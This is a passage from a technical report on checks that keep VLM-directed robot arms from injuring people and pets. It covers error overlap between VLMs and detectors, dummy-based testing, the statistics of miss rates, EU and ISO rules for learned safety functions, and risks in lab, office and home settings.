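A detector's errors may overlap less with a VLM's. Zhang used a text-prompted detector to find the region to blur, and blurred the whole picture when it found nothing. Blurring the whole picture nearly always changed the VLM's answer, so when the answer stayed the same, the detector had presumably located the region in most cases. Zhang also found that each VLM's image-processing component usually registered the blur even when the answer didn't change.

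Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, examined whether two small VLMs had encoded the evidence needed to answer questions about objects and their colour, material or shape. They estimate that 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's occurred even though the model had encoded that evidence. A detector using the same picture has a fair chance of avoiding such errors. In the remaining 16% and 30%, the model had not encoded the evidence, and the picture itself may have contained too little of it.

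This allows a rough guess at the overlap. If a detector misses every scene for which the VLM encoded no evidence, and 5% of the others, it would fail to catch between 1.0 and 1.7 of the VLM's 5 misses. Questions about colour and shape are a weak proxy for recognising fingertips, so the guess could be well off.

The overlap may also grow as VLMs improve. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) describes an older captioning model that recognised the people in a picture but left them out of its caption, which newer models rarely do. A detector would have caught many of those people. If better VLMs fix the easy errors first, more of the remaining errors will come from pictures that show too little for any model to get right.

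A team can measure the overlap on its own scenes by running the detector on every scene that the VLM missed. If the VLM misses 5% of scenes with a living being, the team needs about 1,000 such scenes to collect 50 misses. If the detector then misses 25 of those 50, the true overlap is probably between 36% and 64%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out independence.

### Testing without putting anyone at risk

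Staff can test most of the checks on recordings, so nobody has to be near a moving arm. While the arm has no power, they can use the robot's own cameras to photograph hands, pets, and children with their parents. The software then processes the pictures as if they were live, and its log shows which tasks it would have approved.

Each scene with a living being needs a matching scene without one. Otherwise a check that always reports a person would get full marks.

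| Living being present | Matching scene |
|---|---|
| Child's bare hand at the edge of the picture | Doll's hand in the same place |
| Gloved hand around a mug | Empty glove beside the mug |
| Toddler asleep under a blanket | Same blanket, bunched up |
| Curled-up cat on a low table | Lifelike toy cat |
| Person's arm in a sleeve | Shirt over the back of a chair |

Jindal and colleagues generated their test material from injury reports, so they put no one at risk, but they left out ambiguous items. A robot's test set should include ambiguous pictures for which "possibly a person" is the right answer.

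Tests should also measure timing, because a robot's check fails if it recognises a hand a second too late to prevent an injury. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment in a clip when someone could still have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human raters' in 56% of the clips.

Testing whether the arm stops and the gripper reopens requires a moving robot, and jointed dummies can take the place of people in these tests. The dummy has to produce whatever the sensor measures. A vinyl hand at room temperature won't trigger a thermal camera or a capacitive skin, so the hand has to be warm and filled with salty gel. To test radar, the dummy's chest has to move by a few millimetres. A force gauge inside a finger measures how hard the gripper squeezes.

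A dummy is a poor test of whether a VLM recognizes people, because a VLM that calls it a mannequin is right. In tests with a dummy, the team can either set the software to treat mannequins as people or feed it a recorded picture of a real hand.

Results should be reported separately for children, adults, different skin tones, cats, dogs and smaller pets, and within each group for whole bodies, close-ups and partly hidden views. An overall average could look excellent even if the checks did badly on some of these, because most of the pictures show standing adults.

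### How many trials are enough?

If a check has a true miss rate of p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a team that sees no misses in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss in the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a miss.

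The rule applies to each group separately. A team that runs 3,000 scenes without a miss can claim an overall miss rate below 0.1%. If 30 of those scenes show a toddler's hand at the edge of the picture, the team can claim only a miss rate below about 10% for that view.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one ten-second video are closer to one trial than to 300. For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues counted a frame as new only after the car had travelled between 1 and 10 metres. In a kitchen, each new trial should have a different person or animal, or at least a new pose, position and light.

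The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would let a robot in an institution such as a care home work with less supervision after 400 supervised hours if people had intervened no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours. But even 400 hours without an intervention would support only the claim that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals to be revised as evidence comes in.

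Functional-safety standards require far lower rates. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from a to e, and grade d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot makes 30 attempts an hour and a living being is within reach in one of every hundred attempts, a check with a 1% miss rate would miss one 0.003 times an hour, 3,000 times the limit.

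This comparison is too harsh in some ways, because most misses would injure nobody and the standard's figures mainly cover hardware faults. But a team that wanted to meet the limit with this check alone would need a miss rate of one in 300,000. Showing that would take about 900,000 independent scenes without a miss.

Combining checks would make testing much easier if the checks were independent. Two checks would each need a miss rate of only about one in 550, and about 2,000 scenes per check would be enough to show that by the method of Gottschalk and colleagues. But if their misses had a correlation of 0.60, the same two checks would both miss about one scene in 900, over 300 times the target rate. The smaller test therefore depends on the checks being independent, which itself takes a lot of data to verify.

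### Can a learned detector be the safety function?

Engineers and regulators disagree about how far to rely on a model that has learned from examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that AI controls. In the counter scene, a learned hand detector that triggers the protective stop would be AI inside the safety function, while a light curtain around an arm that a VLM directs would be a conventional guard.

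The case for conventional guards is that engineers can calculate how often they fail. By contrast, Ding and colleagues write that a learned monitor, built by other researchers to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, produces a probability and not a guarantee that an assessor could certify.

A robot that has to touch things in a shared room needs some way to distinguish people from objects. The argument for learned detectors is that conventional sensors can't do this on their own. A light curtain, for instance, can't let an arm reach for a sponge while keeping it away from fingers next to the sponge.

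Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can define the robot's surroundings precisely enough for test results to remain valid. This is plausible for one bench with fixed lighting and adult staff, but much harder for a family kitchen.

ISO and IEC are still writing international guidance on functional safety and AI, the technical specification TS 22440. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that Part 2 will cover both approaches. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

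EU law allows learned safety functions but requires an independent body to assess them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Annex I lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that always need this assessment. Other devices that detect people, such as light curtains, are in a more lenient part of the annex. Manufacturers may assess products in that part themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

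It is unclear whether an ordinary person detector counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term and most detectors stop learning before they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broad reading, under which a pre-trained model would count if its training lets it adapt its behaviour. On a narrow reading, only systems that keep learning in use would count, so a frozen detector could be exempt from the mandatory assessment. The European Commission planned to publish its guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions (2026), but had released only draft chapters by October. A fleet that collects data is more likely to count than most machines, because its recordings may later be used to retrain its own models.

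When an outside body has to assess a learned system built into a machine, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) limit the assessment to that system rather than the whole machine. An assessor could therefore approve the detector without checking whether the gripper lets go of a finger.

The EU's AI Act would have added further duties for such systems, but a 2026 amendment moved them to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into that regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), which gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027.

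Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that this leaves a gap, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data quality and bias. Those duties are directly relevant to a detector that misses children more often than adults. The manufacturers' *Joint industry position* asks the Commission to postpone the assessment rules for learned safety components by at least 24 months. The Department for the Economy reports the UK government's view that few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold, so the practical effect may be small for now.

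Another rule in the Machinery Regulation may matter more for robots that propose their own tasks. The control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A robot that invents tasks has no fixed list to stay within. Its manufacturer might define the task broadly, for example as picking up loose objects under 1 kg from tables in one room, but would then need a way to exclude living beings. The regulation also requires manufacturers to enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, which would help investigators find out what a robot had mistaken a hand for.

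### A fenced lab, an office and a home

The same checks leave very different risks in different places because living beings are in reach more often in some places than in others. The table uses the same assumed 5% miss rates as before. The numbers of proposals with a living being in reach are guesses.

| Setting | Living being in reach, per 10,000 proposals | VLM alone misses | With an independent detector | With a detector that misses half of the VLM's misses |
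|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced lab | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Staffed office | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Home with a toddler and a cat | 3,000 | 150 | 7.5 | 75 |

In a fenced lab, the fence provides most of the protection. A light curtain or gate switch should stop the arm when somebody enters, and a person should have to press reset outside the fence after checking that nobody is still inside. A detector mainly helps catch someone who was overlooked at reset. The prompt may then not need a rule about living beings. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it may not apply here.

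In a staffed office, a fence would defeat the purpose of collecting varied data, but the robot loses little by skipping scenes with people in them. Either the VLM or a detector with its own camera should be able to block every task in a scene where a person is near. A safety-rated scanner should protect people from the moving base, and the gripper's force limit should protect anyone the other checks miss. Testing should focus on seated people, clothes that people are wearing, and hands around cups.

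The office also needs a supervisor, but a supervisor can't watch several robots closely for hours. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must consider the need to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A company that builds robots for its own offices would count as their manufacturer under the regulation, and the research exemption probably wouldn't cover an ordinary office.

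A home with a toddler and a cat is the hardest case, and the table probably understates the difficulty. Its figures are based on the assumption that the checks work as well there as in the office, but toddlers and curled-up cats are harder for both cameras and floor-level sensors to detect. The numbers are consistent with Eide and Holt's proposal that evidence from an institution should never justify use in a private household. An office fleet with a clean record over 10,000 proposals would have met a living being in reach only about 100 times, while the home robot would do so in its first 330 or so proposals.

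The safest arrangement is to collect data when the toddler is out and the cat is in another room. A switch can stop the arm if somebody opens the door, but an adult still has to look under the sofa before pressing start. If the family and the robot have to share the room, the robot should choose from a short list of approved tasks and skip any scene with a person or animal in reach. Its gripper should squeeze with at most about 10 newtons and back off from anything that conducts electricity like a body. An adult should stay close enough to pull the child away. That adult could supervise only one robot, so the family would collect data slowly.
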